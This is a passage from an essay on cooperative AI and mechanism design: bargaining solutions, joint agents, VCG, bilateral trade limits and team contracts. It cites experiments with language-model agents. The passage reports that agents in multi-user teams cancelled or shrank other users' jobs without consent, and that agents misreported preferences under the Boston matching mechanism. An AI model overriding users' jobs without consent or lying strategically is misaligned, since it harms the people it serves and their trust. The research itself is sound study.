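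| More resources never hurt anyone | No | No | Yes | Only if each party's best possible gain stays the same |

Under that assumption, the Nash product is the only rule that is impartial, wastes no gains and has the first two properties in the table. Its weakness is that improving an option for one person can leave another worse off. If a new direct flight makes Athens worth 14 to Mina, the product for Athens rises to 42 and the group goes there instead of Berlin. Theo then drops from 5 to 3, even though the flight made neither city worse for him.

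The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution keeps them in Berlin in that case. But adding Dublin, worth 24 to Mina and 1 to Theo, doubles Mina's best possible gain. Athens now gives each of them exactly half of their best possible gain, so the choice moves from Berlin to Athens, even though only the sum rule would choose Dublin. Theo again loses 2. Clifton says that more resources never hurt anyone under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but this example shows that the claim needs the qualification in the table.

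The Nash product also helps predict agreements. When two parties take turns making offers, their agreement should approach the Nash solution as they become more patient. But Clifton notes that people in bargaining experiments often settle on other outcomes.

### Disagreement about the rule

Mina gets 12 under the sum, 8 under the Nash product and 6 under the worst-off rule, while Theo gets 3, 5 and 6. Mina therefore does best under the sum and Theo under the worst-off rule, so if they argue about which principle is fair, they may just be repeating their argument about Athens and Cairo. Even people who argue in good faith can choose different rules, and if they build those rules into their agents before the agents meet, the agents may fail to agree on anything.

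*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a small game to study agents that follow different rules for choosing an outcome. Two players each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2, and if they choose differently, both get 0. Bach gives the highest total payoff, while Stravinsky is best for the worse-off player. Deciding by a shared coin toss gives the highest Nash product (the product of the players' expected payoffs), 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert. If one player aims for the highest total and the other aims for the best result for the worse-off player, they choose different concerts and both get 0.

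The rules still help exclude unreasonable demands. If the players could choose between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial rule would select the second. If the game is symmetric, with payoffs of (3, 2) at one concert and (2, 3) at the other, a fair coin toss satisfies every impartial rule.

Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them. In games like the prisoner's dilemma, where there is one obvious way to cooperate, the pairs usually cooperated. In asymmetric bargaining games, pairs did slightly worse when both agents followed the same welfare function and much worse when the two agents followed different ones. In a coin-collecting game, some agents mistook the other's attempt at a more equal split for cheating and punished it.

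Agents did better when they could accept more than one rule. Stastny and colleagues gave an agent a set of acceptable rules. When its counterpart seemed to be following a different rule, the agent tried another from its set, and it punished only real cheating. In the repeated concert game, coordination failed only if the two agents' sets had no rule in common.

A stubborn agent can exploit a flexible one. In the concert game, suppose two flexible agents attend each concert half the time, which gives the Bach lover an average of 3. A stubborn agent would get the Bach lover 4 against a flexible opponent, but 0 against a stubborn one, where a flexible agent would have got 2. The Stravinsky lover has the same incentives on a smaller scale. Each principal therefore wants a stubborn agent if the other principal's agent is flexible. The experiments used simple games in which the agents knew each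 other's payoffs. Real negotiators have to guess them, so I expect they would find it even harder to tell whether an opponent is greedy or has a different idea of fairness.

Choosing the rule early can make the dispute less heated. If Mina and Theo expect many trips, and each is equally likely to be in either position, maximizing the sum gives each an average of 7.5 per trip, compared with 6.5 for the Nash product and 6 for the worst-off rule. Harsanyi defended the sum with a similar thought experiment, in which an observer has an equal chance of being anyone in society. The philosopher John Rawls thought that people in such a position would protect themselves against the worst outcome instead. A firm that is always on the same side of a deal has little reason to think as if it could be on either side. Some improvements don't require an agreed rule, because every principal prefers them to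 the default.

### One agent for everyone

If principals can agree on a target, they could give it to a single joint agent instead of building separate agents that have to cooperate. This removes the game between the agents, although each principal can still misrepresent its preferences to the joint agent. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) discuss examples ranging from a family's household robots to an AI system that two countries own together. They worry that countries unable to agree on what a joint system should do might race to build their own.

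The best direct evidence on joint agents comes from four settings simulated by Paliskara and colleagues: a shared computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a queue for merging software fixes, and group orders and bookings. In every setting, teams with one agent per user did worse than a single agent serving everyone. On the computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents without messages between them reached 7% of the best attainable value, about a ninth of what the single agent achieved.

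In the group orders and bookings, between 4 and 16 people shared a food order or a place to stay, and one of them made a special request. For example, someone might want just a side dish, or offer to pay more of the bill to make the stay cheaper for everyone else. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. In 94–99% of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had messaged the agent that placed it about the request, but that agent had seen the message only 47–67% of the time. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these cases succeeded with the check, compared with 46% when they were rerun without it.

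That failure has little to do with fairness or conflicting aims. The merge queue is closer to a case where the agents lacked a target. When teams merged two fixes, they put the more valuable one first in only 19–49% of pairs, while the single agent did so in 97–100%. For the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a team leader, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. When they instructed it to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight users beat the single agent, though teams of sixteen did not. Separate agents that accept a common ranking may therefore be able to gain much of a joint agent's advantage.

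The researchers set the value of each job themselves, but real principals would argue about those values. A high total value can also hide bad treatment of individual users. Runs in which agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario in which they didn't.

### Principals with different beliefs

Harsanyi's weighted sum assumes that the principals agree on how likely each outcome is. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, showed that fixed weights can fail the principals of a joint agent when the principals disagree about these probabilities. Critch and Russell illustrate this with Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it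 will be green.

If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet to splitting. No robot with fixed weights can carry out the bet. Regardless of the cake's color, such a robot gives Bob the whole cake if Alice's weight is below 1/3, splits it if her weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is above 2/3.

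Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, give the general condition. A joint agent's plan is Pareto optimal, meaning that it leaves no room for a Pareto improvement, if and only if at every step it maximises the principals' expected utilities with these priorities:

priority of principal j = wⱼ × Pⱼ(observations so far)

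Here wⱼ is principal j's starting weight, and Pⱼ is the probability that principal j's original beliefs assigned to the agent's later observations, given the agent's actions. The agent also uses each principal's own beliefs to judge what is good for that principal. If all the principals have the same beliefs, the probabilities are equal and the relative priorities never change, which gives Harsanyi's fixed weights.

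With equal starting weights, a red cake shifts the priorities to 90:10 in Alice's favour. Giving her the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, and splitting it scores 20. If Alice had been only 60% sure of red and Bob 60% sure of green, the whole cake would have scored 18 and the robot would have split it, so small disagreements don't necessarily change what an agent does.

Desai and colleagues tested a simple version on a simulated frozen lake. One principal wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that a move fails 20% of the time. In a world where moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each success multiplied the doubtful principal's relative priority by 0.8. After eight successes in a row, that priority had fallen to about 17% of its original level, and the agent turned towards goal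 1. In a world where moves sometimes failed, the agent's first move failed, and the confident principal's priority dropped to zero at once because that principal had ruled out failure.

It is not obvious that principals should want this. Whatever the cake's colour, the bet produces a total of 30, while a split produces 40. Alice and Bob both accept the bet only because at least one of them is badly wrong. Greaves cites an argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people deserve deference about their tastes but not about their factual beliefs. On that view, the agreement between Alice and Bob carries little weight. The result also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Critch and Russell acknowledge that people would normally revise their views on learning of such a disagreement, and suggest that principals first share what they know.

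The party who loses the bet may also want to leave once the evidence comes in. On the frozen lake, the doubtful principal's forecast of its own future reward stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. Each party can expect 27 from the bet only if neither can take back the robot after seeing the cake.

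## Getting honest reports from principals and agents

The rules for choosing Mina and Theo's trip work as intended only if both report their true scores, and Theo has a reason to misstate his. Under the sum rule, honest reports lead to Athens, which he scores at only 3. If he claims that Cairo is worth 10 to him instead of 6, Cairo's total rises to 16, one more than Athens's, and he gets his favourite city. Mina can respond by exaggerating how much she likes Athens. A designer who wants the highest true total therefore needs rules under which neither of them gains by exaggerating.

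### The revelation principle

Because of the revelation principle, a designer doesn't need to check every possible set of rules, such as sealed bids, several rounds of voting or haggling, which would be impossible. The principle states that if a mechanism produces some outcome in equilibrium, so does a mechanism that asks the participants for their types and makes it optimal to report them honestly.

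The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) gives a short proof. It starts with any mechanism and one of its equilibria, in which a participant of type t sends the message m(t). In a second mechanism, participants report their types, and the mechanism enters m(t) in the original one for anyone who reports t. Someone of type t who falsely reports t′ gets the result of sending m(t′). Because the original play was an equilibrium, m(t) was already that person's best message, so no false report does better than t. Everyone reports honestly, and the outcomes are the same as before.

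Suppose the marketplace sells a bicycle at the midpoint of two sealed prices, and everyone knows that each side's value is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) describes an equilibrium, found by Chatterjee and Samuelson, in which the seller asks for two-thirds of her value plus $25 and the buyer offers two-thirds of his value plus $8.33. Celine values the bike at $40, so she asks for $51.67. Rowan values it at $80, so he offers $61.67, and the bike sells for $56.67. In the honest version, they report their true values of $40 and $80, the marketplace applies the two formulas for them, and the price is again $56.67.

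The honest version also misses the same trades. If the bike is worth $65 to Celine, the formulas give an asking price of $68.33 and an offer of $61.67, so there is no sale. The principle is mainly useful for proving limits, because if no honest mechanism achieves a result, no mechanism does.

The revelation principle guarantees only that honesty is one equilibrium, and there may be worse ones. The midpoint rule has infinitely many equilibria, with gains from trade ranging from the best attainable level down to zero. The proof also assumes that people play an equilibrium. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) shows that the principle fails if people think only a few steps ahead about each other's reasoning. Myerson extended the principle to cases where a participant's effort is unobservable, but it can fail when rival principals offer separate mechanisms to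 the same agent.

### Honesty without payments

Ideally, honesty would be a dominant strategy, so nobody would have to guess what others will report. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that this is rarely possible without payments. If at least three options can win and people may rank them in any way, the only rule that makes honesty dominant is dictatorship, in which one person always gets their favourite option. A proof of their theorem translates directly into a proof of Arrow's, and vice versa.

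With only two options, majority voting makes honest voting a dominant strategy, because switching your vote can only help the side you oppose. But *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) points out that majority voting ignores how much people care. A majority who would be slightly worse off can block a project that would help a few people enormously.

Another way around the theorem is to restrict what people can have preferences about. In a matching problem, such as assigning students to schools, each participant may care only about their own place. Participants can then choose in random order from the places left, a rule called random serial dictatorship, and nobody gains by passing over their favourite. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) found that AI agents mostly reported truthfully under this rule and under deferred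 acceptance, a common school admissions procedure that also makes honesty a dominant strategy for applicants.

The agents behaved differently under the Boston mechanism, which gives each place to applicants who ranked it first before considering anyone else. An applicant who honestly ranks a popular place first may therefore lose their second choice too. Agents that misreported their rankings under this rule got better matches. They did worse under a modified version of deferred acceptance where profitable lies are harder to find, and their misreports often backfired. The agents knew the others' preferences and the number of places, which makes successful lying easier than usual.

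Agents who only give advice don't necessarily exploit their private information. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tested eight language models in a standard economic model of advice without payments. An adviser knows a number and wants the listener to act as if it were slightly higher. In theory, the adviser reveals only a range containing the number. The models instead reported the number plus this bias, so a listener who knew the bias could subtract it to recover the number.

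When the experimenters told the models how many ranges the equilibrium had, the reasoning models could work out the ranges, and the strongest one stated them exactly in 84–99% of its messages. But this vaguer advice increased the adviser's loss in 29 of 32 comparisons, because the listener had already learned to correct for the adviser's behaviour. The experiment therefore can't show whether the models would stay candid if vagueness reduced the adviser's loss.

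### Making people pay for their effect on others

Payments are a more general way around Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem. Everyone prefers more money to less, so a designer who can charge people no longer has to allow for every possible ranking of outcomes. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves built on an idea of William Vickrey's to show that people won't always understate their willingness to pay for a shared benefit, as economists before 1970 generally thought they would. The result is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism.

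Suppose a café, a bookshop and a garage must decide whether to close their street to cars on Saturdays. The closure is worth $50 to the café and $20 to the bookshop, but it costs the garage $60. Each reports its net value, and the street closes if the sum is positive. A business pays only if its report changes the decision, and the payment equals the net loss that the change causes the others.

| | Net value | Sum of the others' reports | Payment | Final gain |
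|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café | 50 | −40 | 40 | 10 |
| Bookshop | 20 | −10 | 10 | 10 |
| Garage | −60 | 70 | 0 | −60 |

The values add up to 10, so the closure goes ahead. Without the café's report, the sum would be −40, so the café pays $40. The bookshop pays $10 for the same reason. The garage pays nothing because the street would close with or without its report.

The café can in effect buy the closure for $40, a price it can't change because it depends only on what the others report. The closure is worth $50 to the café, so it wants to buy, and it can do so by reporting honestly. If the closure were worth only $30, the café would avoid buying it by reporting honestly, and would end up $10 worse off if it falsely claimed $50. The garage could stop the closure by reporting a loss above $70, but it would then have to pay $70 to avoid a loss of $60.

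The same argument works for anyone. Let v be a participant's true value and S the sum of the other reports. The participant's payoff is:

payoff = (v + S, if the project goes ahead; otherwise 0) − (S, if S is positive; otherwise 0)

The participant's report cannot change the second bracket. The first is highest if the project goes ahead exactly when v + S is positive, which reporting v ensures. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy. A second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, applies the same idea to a single item.

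### What VCG costs

The café and the bookshop pay $50 in total for a closure that creates only $10 of value. If the money leaves the group, the three businesses are together $40 worse off than if they had left the street open.

Returning the money would undermine the incentive to report honestly. Suppose the three share it equally, so that each gets $16.67. The garage now benefits when the others pay more. If it claims a loss of $69 instead of $60, the street still closes, but the café pays $49 and the bookshop $19. The garage's share rises to $22.67, so it gains $6 by lying.

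Osborne and Rubinstein state that no other payment scheme can make honesty a dominant strategy, always choose the efficient option and always balance the budget. They suggest an example in which two people each value a project at 4, −1 or −5. If payments balance and the scheme treats both people alike, neither pays when their reports match.

- If one person reports −5, the project never goes ahead, so the other person's payment can't depend on their own report without giving them a reason to lie. Since nobody pays when both report −5, nobody pays when the reports are −5 and 4 either.
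- If one person reports 4, the project goes ahead whether the other reports 4 or −1, so those two reports must carry the same payment. Nobody pays when both report 4, so nobody pays when the reports are 4 and −1.

Someone who values the project at −1 and faces a report of 4 therefore loses 1 by reporting honestly. A false report of −5 stops the project at no loss to them, so honesty isn't a dominant strategy.

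The garage loses $60 from the closure and gets no compensation, so it would refuse to take part if that could prevent the closure. VCG therefore violates the participation constraint if the default outcome is an open street. The café and bookshop together gain enough to compensate the garage, but promising compensation would encourage the garage to exaggerate its loss.

VCG is also vulnerable to collusion. If the café and bookshop each claim that the closure is worth $100, neither report is decisive and both get the closure without paying. This is a concern when participants send agents that can message each other. The mechanism can also favour the rich. In another of Osborne and Rubinstein's examples, two wealthy people would pay 100 each for a project, while 99 poor people would each pay 1 to prevent it. The project goes ahead and the wealthy pay nothing, because either one's report alone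 would outweigh the opponents' total of 99.

### Balancing the budget on average

Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, and independently Kenneth Arrow, found a way to balance the budget by accepting a weaker guarantee of honesty. In their expected-externality mechanism, honesty is each participant's best choice on average, provided that the others are honest too. Each participant receives the value that the others are expected to get from the decisions its report leads to. The others fund this payment, so the payments always sum to zero.

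For example, suppose two shops are considering a shared sign. Each shop is equally likely to gain $6 from it or lose $4, and only that shop knows which. The sign goes up unless both would lose.

- A shop that reports a gain ensures that the sign goes up. The other shop then expects (6 − 4)/2 = $1, so the reporting shop receives $1.
- A shop that reports a loss lets the sign go up only if the other shop gains. The other shop then expects 6/2 = $3, so the reporting shop receives $3.

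Each shop also funds the other's payment, which averages $2. A shop that would gain from the sign expects 6 + 1 − 2 = $5 if it is honest and 3 + 3 − 2 = $4 if it lies. A shop that would lose from the sign expects −2 + 3 − 2 = −$1 if it is honest and −4 + 1 − 2 = −$5 if it lies. Both types therefore do better by being honest, and all the money stays between the shops.

But a shop that knows it will lose would rather the street stayed without a sign, and no other balanced scheme that chooses efficiently can fix this. A shop that gains from the sign could pose as one that loses. The sign would still go up half the time, and the shop would then do $10 better than a real loser. To discourage this, the scheme must give shops that gain at least $5 more on average than shops that lose. The sign is worth only $2 per shop on average, so at least one shop must expect to lose at least $0.50 if it is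 the losing type.

The shops can avoid the problem by signing up before they learn their types, when each expects to gain $2. The mechanism also relies on everyone agreeing about the probabilities, and Alice and Bob disagreed about them in the cake example.

Voluntary participation is a bigger obstacle in larger groups. Mailath and Postlewaite proved that if everyone must consent to a shared project, the chance of funding it can fall to zero as the group grows, even when everyone knows the project could make them all better off. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences suggests that this may help explain why English villages enclosed fields and drained marshes much earlier than French villages, which, unlike English ones, required unanimity for such decisions.

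### The limits of bargaining between two parties

Celine and Rowan face a similar obstacle even though only two people are involved. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem considers a seller and a buyer whose private values are independent and can fall anywhere in two overlapping ranges. No mechanism can then satisfy all of the following conditions:

- Honest reporting is an equilibrium.
- Neither party expects to lose by taking part, given what they know about their own value.
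- Nobody outside the deal subsidises it.
- The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more, and only then.

By the revelation principle, this rules out every form of haggling as well as every sealed-bid rule. The textbook chapter *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* explains that a party has a reason to be honest about its value only if it receives the whole gain from trade. VCG would do this by charging Rowan $40, which is Celine's value, and paying Celine $80, which is Rowan's value. Each would gain the full $40, but somebody would have to cover the $40 difference between the two payments.

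If both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, efficient trade yields an expected gain of 1/6. Giving each party that amount costs 1/3, so the mechanism needs a subsidy of 1/6. Without a subsidy, the best feasible mechanism allows trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. Its expected gain is 9/64, about 84% of the efficient level. The midpoint rule matches this mechanism in the equilibrium described above, so the $15 gap between Celine at $65 and Rowan at $80 is too small for a sale.

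| Rule | When trade happens | Expected total gain | Share of efficient gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient trade, with a subsidy | The buyer values the item more | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best rule without a subsidy | The gap is at least 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | The seller's value is below 1/2 and the buyer's above it | 1/8 | 75% |
| Broker who maximises profit | The gap is at least 1/2 | 1/12 | 50% |

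The fixed price makes honest reporting a dominant strategy, which may be worth the extra missed trades if agents can't be relied on to find an equilibrium. The last row shows a risk of letting a commercial platform design the mechanism. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that a broker who controls all trade between the parties earns the most by preventing many worthwhile sales, and the broker in this example keeps half of the gains from the remaining sales.

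The theorem depends on its assumptions. If the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. Markets with many buyers and sellers can come close to efficiency, and two partners who each own part of an asset can sometimes divide it efficiently.

Less information can help too. Schottmüller (2023), in *Optimal information structures in bilateral trade*, considers a buyer who learns only whether the item is worth more than 1/3 and a seller who learns only whether it is worth less than 2/3. A fixed price of 1/2 then achieves 89% of the efficient gain, and a more refined version achieves 97.5%. Giving an agent only a rough description of its principal's wishes wouldn't have this effect, because a principal who knows that the bike is worth $40 won't describe its value as high if that leads to a purchase at $50.

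### Reporting to your own agent

So far the participants have reported directly to the mechanism, but a principal with an agent reports to the agent first. Even if the mechanism rewards honest bids, the principal may do better by misleading the agent, as some buyers did in Liang and Xu's bargaining experiments when they understated their patience.

*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies this problem for agents that learn from repeated play. In one of its examples, adapted here to use rounder numbers, two firms make the same product at a cost of $60 a unit, and the price is $120 minus the total quantity. Each firm tells its agent the cost, and the agents learn how much to produce. If both firms are honest, each agent settles on 20 units and each firm earns $400.

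Now suppose one firm tells its agent that the cost is $45. That agent produces 30 units, and the rival's agent learns to cut back to 15. The dishonest firm earns $450 and its rival $225. But the rival can lie too. In the equilibrium between the firms, both claim a cost of $48, both agents produce 24 units, and each firm earns only $288. In another of Kolumbus and Nisan's examples, however, both principals end up better off than if they had been honest with their agents.

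Dube, in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, gives a general formula for the temptation to lie when the other participants' behaviour is fixed. An agent turns each possible report into an action, such as a bid. Call an action reachable if some report leads to it. The agent's within-range regret is:

within-range regret = principal's payoff from the best reachable action − principal's payoff from the action that an honest report leads to

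Within-range regret equals the most that the principal can gain by lying, because choosing a report amounts to choosing a reachable action, and the best lie therefore leads to the best reachable action. If within-range regret is zero, the principal can't do better than tell the truth. That alone doesn't make an agent good, since an agent that ignores its instructions and always bids $10 also has zero within-range regret.

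Suppose an advertiser values a slot at $200, and a rival's bid is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $300. The agent bids whatever value the advertiser reports. In a second-price auction, bidding $200 is optimal, so the advertiser should report honestly. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, an honest report earns nothing because the agent pays $200 whenever it wins. Reporting $100 wins a third of the time at a profit of $100, so the expected gain, and therefore the within-range regret, is $33.33.

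The answer reverses if the agent bids half of the reported value. Honesty is then optimal in the first-price auction, while in the second-price auction the advertiser should report $400. Dube presents the formula as a generalisation of an earlier result by Kolumbus and Nisan, who found that users of learning agents prefer to be honest in first-price auctions and gain by lying in second-price ones. A designer who chooses an auction because it rewards honest bids must therefore check how the agents turn reports into bids.

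Limits on an agent can also tempt the principal to misreport. Suppose a prudence rule stops the agent from bidding more than 40% of the reported value. The best bid in the first-price auction is $100, half the advertiser's true value of $200, but an honest report allows a bid of only $80. The advertiser can get the $100 bid by reporting $250, which is 1.25 times the true value.

Dube proves that this conflict is general. If a limit prevents an honest report from leading to the principal's best option, but another report still leads to it, the principal gains by lying. A designer can keep honesty optimal only by making the best option unreachable or by not interfering with the agent's response to an honest report.

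In 60,000 random games, Dube compared within-range regret with ordinary regret, which also counts actions that no report can produce. Within-range regret was smaller in 58% of the games and averaged 1.17, versus 1.64 for ordinary regret. It was zero in 20% of the games, so a principal had no reason to lie in those games, even though some of these agents could have played better.

Dube also tested 25 language models from five companies as bidding agents in the first-price auction. Dube told the models to maximise the client's expected profit, but not that the experiment would count only 40% of any bid amount above $40. With a true value of $200, most models responded to an honest report by bidding $100, which the rule cut to $64. The client did best by reporting $375, which brought the final bid to about $99 and raised the expected profit by $4.32. Lying raised the client's expected profit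 with every model, and the best reports averaged between 1.2 and 1.8 times the true value.

This is weaker evidence about AI agents than one might expect from the number of models, because seventeen of them made identical bids and the hidden cut makes lying profitable almost automatically once a model bids sensibly. The test shows that a designer can measure the incentive to lie by trying different reports. The designer needs to repeat the measurement when a provider updates the model, because the same description may then lead to a different bid.

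### Principals who cannot describe what they want

A principal with good reason to be honest may still fail to explain its preferences. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares written instructions with past choices as ways of informing an agent. The 267 American participants each chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them, and then made 13 new choices themselves. Their bonuses depended partly on the agents' choices, so they had a reason to write useful instructions.

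Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74% of the new choices when it saw a participant's past choices, 71% when it saw the written instructions, and 65% when it had no information about the participant. The past choices were quick to collect, because two were enough to match the written instructions, provided they came from the harder questions and not from ones where almost everyone would choose the same lottery.

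The participants' instructions seem to have failed because they left out useful information. When Claude wrote instructions based on each participant's 13 choices, an agent that followed them predicted 73% of the new choices. Claude's instructions were over six times as long as the participants' own and referred to expected value much more often. GPT-5.4 gave similar overall results, although the instructions it wrote were no better than the human ones.

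Past choices had the greatest advantage over written instructions for people whose preferences don't fit expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. For example, someone may prefer a certain prize to a 4/5 chance of a larger one, but prefer a 1/5 chance of the larger prize to a 1/4 chance of the smaller. The second pair is the first with all the chances divided by four, so under the theory the preference shouldn't change. Each such pattern in a participant's choices lowered the accuracy of the agent with written instructions by 4.1 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the agent that saw past choices.

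People who know that a mechanism will use their past choices against them may choose differently, so choices aren't automatically more honest than words, and the designer again has to make honesty worthwhile. Using past choices also doesn't suit everyone. It worked better than written instructions for 46% of participants and worse for 28%, and the rest did equally well with either.

The two sources can also imply different choices. When they did, agents given both sources differed in which they followed. Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Participants were poor judges of which source to provide. Among those for whom the choice of source mattered, 56% picked the more accurate agent, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. A principal could instead make a few extra choices and check which agent predicts them better.

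## Paying several agents who work for one principal

A principal that has explained its wishes perfectly still has to get its agents to act on them. If it can see its agents' results but not their effort, it can at least pay for results. This works fairly well with one agent, but when there are several, each agent's pay also affects how the agents treat each other.

### One agent and hidden effort

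In the gold miner example, hard work raises the chance of a rich find from one-third to two-thirds. The $100 bonus for such a find therefore makes hard work worth an extra $33.33 on average, which is just enough to make up for the effort if the miner puts its cost at $33.33.

But a miner who works hard collects the bonus two times in three, so the owner pays $66.67 on average, twice what the effort costs. Limited liability, the condition that an agent can't end up owing money, prevents the owner from recovering the excess. Without it, the owner could pay $66.67 after a rich find and charge the miner $33.33 after a poor one, which would keep the $100 gap between the two outcomes and reduce average pay to $33.33.

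Risk is the other reason why paying for results is expensive. Suppose an agent's output is its effort a plus luck, effort costs it a²/2, and it receives a fixed salary plus a share b of the output. The agent then chooses a = b. Let σ² be the variance of the luck and r the agent's dislike of risk. In a standard model by Holmstrom and Milgrom, the agent needs an extra ½rσ²b² to accept the gamble, so the principal and agent together gain:

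surplus = b − b²/2 − ½rσ²b²

The surplus is highest when the agent's share is b = 1/(1 + rσ²). If the agent doesn't mind risk, the best share is 1. The agent then in effect buys the project for a fixed fee, works at the efficient level of 1, and creates a surplus of 1/2. If rσ² = 1, the best share is 1/2 and the surplus falls to 1/4.

### Sharing a team's output

Agents can free ride even without luck or risk. Suppose two agents produce a₁ + a₂ and effort again costs each of them a²/2. The surplus is highest when both choose an effort of 1, which yields an output of 2 at a total cost of 1. If they share the output equally, each gets only half of what its extra effort produces and so chooses an effort of 1/2. The surplus is then 3/4 instead of 1. Ten agents with equal shares would each choose 1/10 and create a surplus of 0.95 out of a possible 5.

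Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that no rule that always divides the whole output among the agents makes efficient effort an equilibrium, whether or not the shares are equal. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives a proof that also covers rules with sudden jumps in pay.

If some rule did sustain efforts of 1 from the two agents, it would have to deter each of them from cutting effort to 0.9. That cut saves an agent 0.095 and lowers output from 2 to 1.9, so the agent's pay must fall by at least 0.095 when output is 1.9. Nobody can tell which agent cut effort, so both must lose at least that much, or at least 0.19 in total. But output has fallen by only 0.1, and a rule that always pays out all of the output can't reduce total pay by more than that.

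The remedy is to let someone outside the team keep the output when the team misses its target. If each agent gets 1 when output reaches 2 and nothing otherwise, an agent that slacks saves at most 1/2 in effort but loses 1. Holmstrom saw this as a new role for the principal and as an advantage of firms with outside owners over partnerships.

But the outsider then profits when the agents fail. An outsider who keeps an output of 1.9 could pay one agent 1.1 to slack off slightly and still keep 0.8. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, suggest that this temptation explains why firms rely more on supervision than on such schemes, even though the schemes would save the cost of supervision.

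The remedy also works less well for agents who dislike risk. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) proposes a "massacre" contract, which fines all but one agent after a poor result and gives the fines to the agent who escapes, so no outsider profits. Risk-averse agents fear this lottery more than its average cost would suggest, so they may work efficiently.

Agents in real teams also differ in how much they contribute. Dasaratha, Golub and Shah (2024), in *Contracts for Teams Under Imperfect Observability*, find that the best contract pays agents in proportion to their own productivity and to how strongly their work complements that of other productive agents. For example, a mediocre programmer may deserve a large bonus if they make three good programmers faster.

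### Competition or help

A principal that can measure each agent's output separately can also compare their outputs. Suppose two salespeople face the same market, so their luck has a correlation of 0.8. Paying each for their own sales minus 0.8 times the other's removes 64% of the variance due to luck. In the earlier example with rσ² = 1, the best share then rises from 0.5 to 0.74, and the surplus per agent from 0.25 to 0.37. Holmstrom found that making agents compete is useful only for the information it provides.

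Under this scheme, however, every extra unit that one salesperson sells costs the other about 0.59. Neither has a reason to share leads with the other, and either might gain by sabotaging the other. Edward Lazear showed that, for this reason, a principal may want to narrow the gap between winners' and losers' pay.

The principal could instead reward agents for each other's results. *Cooperation in Hierarchical Organizations* (Itoh, 1991) works out when this is worthwhile. Work usually gets harder the more of it an agent does, so an hour of a colleague's help can be cheaper to buy than another hour from someone already working hard. But the helper's pay then depends on the colleague's luck as well. In Itoh's model, rewarding help is best if and only if the correlation between the agents' luck is below a certain level. It is more likely to be best if the agents don't mind risk much and if their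 tasks are similarly hard and the principal can measure them with similar accuracy.

In Itoh (1991), *Incentives to Help in Multi-agent Situations*, the principal usually wants either strict specialisation or substantial teamwork, rather than a little help between agents. One reason is that if an hour of helping a colleague is as tiring as an hour on the agent's own task, the agent spends every hour on whichever pays more. A small reward for the colleague's results would therefore add risk to the agent's pay without producing any help.

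*Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* (Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux, 2024) surveys other considerations in choosing between collective pay and pay based on comparisons. Collective pay suits work in which one agent's effort makes another's more valuable. Comparisons are better if the principal might understate everyone's performance to save on bonuses, because a fixed prize costs the same whoever wins it. Kambhampati shows that if the principal doesn't know everything the agents could do, the safest contract links their pay. In simple symmetric cases, each agent should earn more when the other does well.

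### Ruling out joint shirking

A contract can make joint work an equilibrium without ruling out a worse one. In the scheme where each agent gets 1 for a joint output of 2, an agent that expects its colleague to do nothing would have to spend 2 on effort to earn 1, so both agents may do nothing.

Winter's *Incentives and Discrimination* (2004) studied what a principal must pay to rule out such outcomes. In a version with two agents, a project succeeds with certainty if both work, with probability one-half if one shirks, and with probability one-quarter if both shirk. Effort costs each agent 1, and the principal pays bonuses only if the project succeeds.

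| Agent's bonus | Colleague's choice | Expected gain from working | Expected gain from shirking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Works | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Shirks | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Works | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | Shirks | 1 | 1 |

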